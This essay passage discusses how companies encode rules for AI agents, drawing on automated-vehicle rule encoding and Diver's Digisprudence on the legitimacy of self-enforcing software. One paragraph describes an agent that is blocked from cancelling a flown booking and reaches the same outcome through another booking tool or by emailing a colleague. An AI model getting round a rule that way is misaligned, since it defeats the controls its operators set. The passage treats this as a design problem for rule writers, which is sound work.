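A benefits form has fixed fields, so its encoders know in advance everything an applicant can enter. Roads are far less predictable, but a car can still only do a few things. Maierhofer and colleagues describe a vehicle by its position, speed, direction and a few similar quantities. Their distance rule applies however the car got too close, whether by accelerating, changing lanes or failing to brake.

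Rules for agents often refer to particular tools, but a general-purpose agent can also send messages, run commands and fill in web forms. If a rule blocks cancel_reservation for flown flights, the agent may cancel the booking through a tool for editing bookings. The airline can instead write the rule about the result, as the traffic encoders did, so that no flown booking may change to "cancelled" by any route. This is Kowalski's integrity constraint applied to the booking database. The constraint fails when the effect occurs outside the airline's records, for example if the agent emails a colleague and persuades him to cancel the booking. General-purpose agents also rarely come with a written policy precise enough to encode, as Hong and colleagues found in their review of benchmarks.

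Company agents have an advantage over cars because many of the facts they need are already in a database. A car has to recognise other vehicles with its cameras and sensors. Westhofen and colleagues describe an engineer who trains the recognition software only on wheeled road vehicles, while the lawyer's definition includes trams. The car then behaves wrongly near rails, even though its distance rule is correct.

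### Rewriting an awkward rule

The German encoders had to work around "as a general rule" because they could not delete it. A company writing rules for agents can delete such a phrase, which is its clearest advantage over people encoding statutes. The car industry provides an example of how to use this advantage.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is a set of formal rules for safe driving by automated vehicles. One rule is not to hit anyone from behind. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) shows that the obvious encoding of this rule imposes a duty the car cannot meet when a collision has become unavoidable through no fault of its own. Nobody can design a controller to obey such a duty, so the paper replaces it with a duty not to *deliberately ensure* a collision, which no longer applies once the collision is unavoidable.

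The new version is easier to implement, but its meaning is different. On its own, it seems to excuse a car that follows too closely and then cannot stop, because the car never ensured the collision and the duty no longer applies once the collision is certain. The engineers therefore need a separate rule on distance. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff also point out that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety has no legal basis. A court examining a crash will apply traffic law, whatever the car's own rules allowed.

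Similarly, an airline can replace "in exceptional circumstances" with a list of five circumstances, and its engine will then enforce the list exactly. But the airline cannot rewrite consumer law or the terms it has already agreed with passengers, and a simpler internal rule may put the agent in breach of both. The airline may also be tempted to keep only the parts of the policy that the engine can check. Each such change may be reasonable, but after a year the policy may protect customers less, without anyone having decided that it should.

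### Who may make a rule that enforces itself?

That last risk is close to the subject of Laurence Diver's *Digisprudence* (2022), which argues that software regulates people's behaviour as laws do, and often more directly, because it determines what they can do. Constitutions stop legislatures from imposing rules arbitrarily, but companies write rules into software in private, with none of the procedures that make legislation legitimate. Diver calls the result "computational legalism", an extreme form of following rules without reflection, which software can easily impose on its users.

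Diver therefore wants people to test software for legitimacy before its release, as well as judge its decisions afterwards, and thinks illegitimate code should not be released at all. The tests concern the form of the code, whatever its commercial purpose. In the thesis that became the book, Diver (2019) lists the qualities that all software facing the public should have. Above all, people must be able to contest it in court. They should be able to find out who made it, what it is for and how it works. It should leave them some choice and pause long enough for them to understand what is happening, and its designers should continue to oversee it and be able to correct it.

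The argument applies more strongly to some agent rules than to others. If a hospital's engine stops an agent from deleting medical records, it mostly restricts a piece of software, and patients lose no freedom. If an airline's engine refuses Tom a free cancellation that the published terms promise him, the rule binds Tom, even though he never deals with the engine directly. Diver's tests matter most for the second kind of rule, which a company could identify by asking whether a refusal would leave somebody outside the company worse off.

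A user can contest a block while it stays in place. The engine can keep the records intact while a person considers whether the deletion was proper, and a cautious engineer would also want the delay that Diver asks for before anything irreversible happens. This answers an objection that someone who cares mainly about safety may raise, that choice and delay weaken prevention because a rule prevents very little if users can switch it off or argue with it until it gives way.

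The two aims conflict when the refusal causes irreversible harm, as when a patient needs a drug tonight or a passenger needs to change a flight that leaves in an hour. A right to complain later does not help either of them. The company has to decide beforehand which rules can cause such harm, and make sure that someone with the power to override them is on duty.
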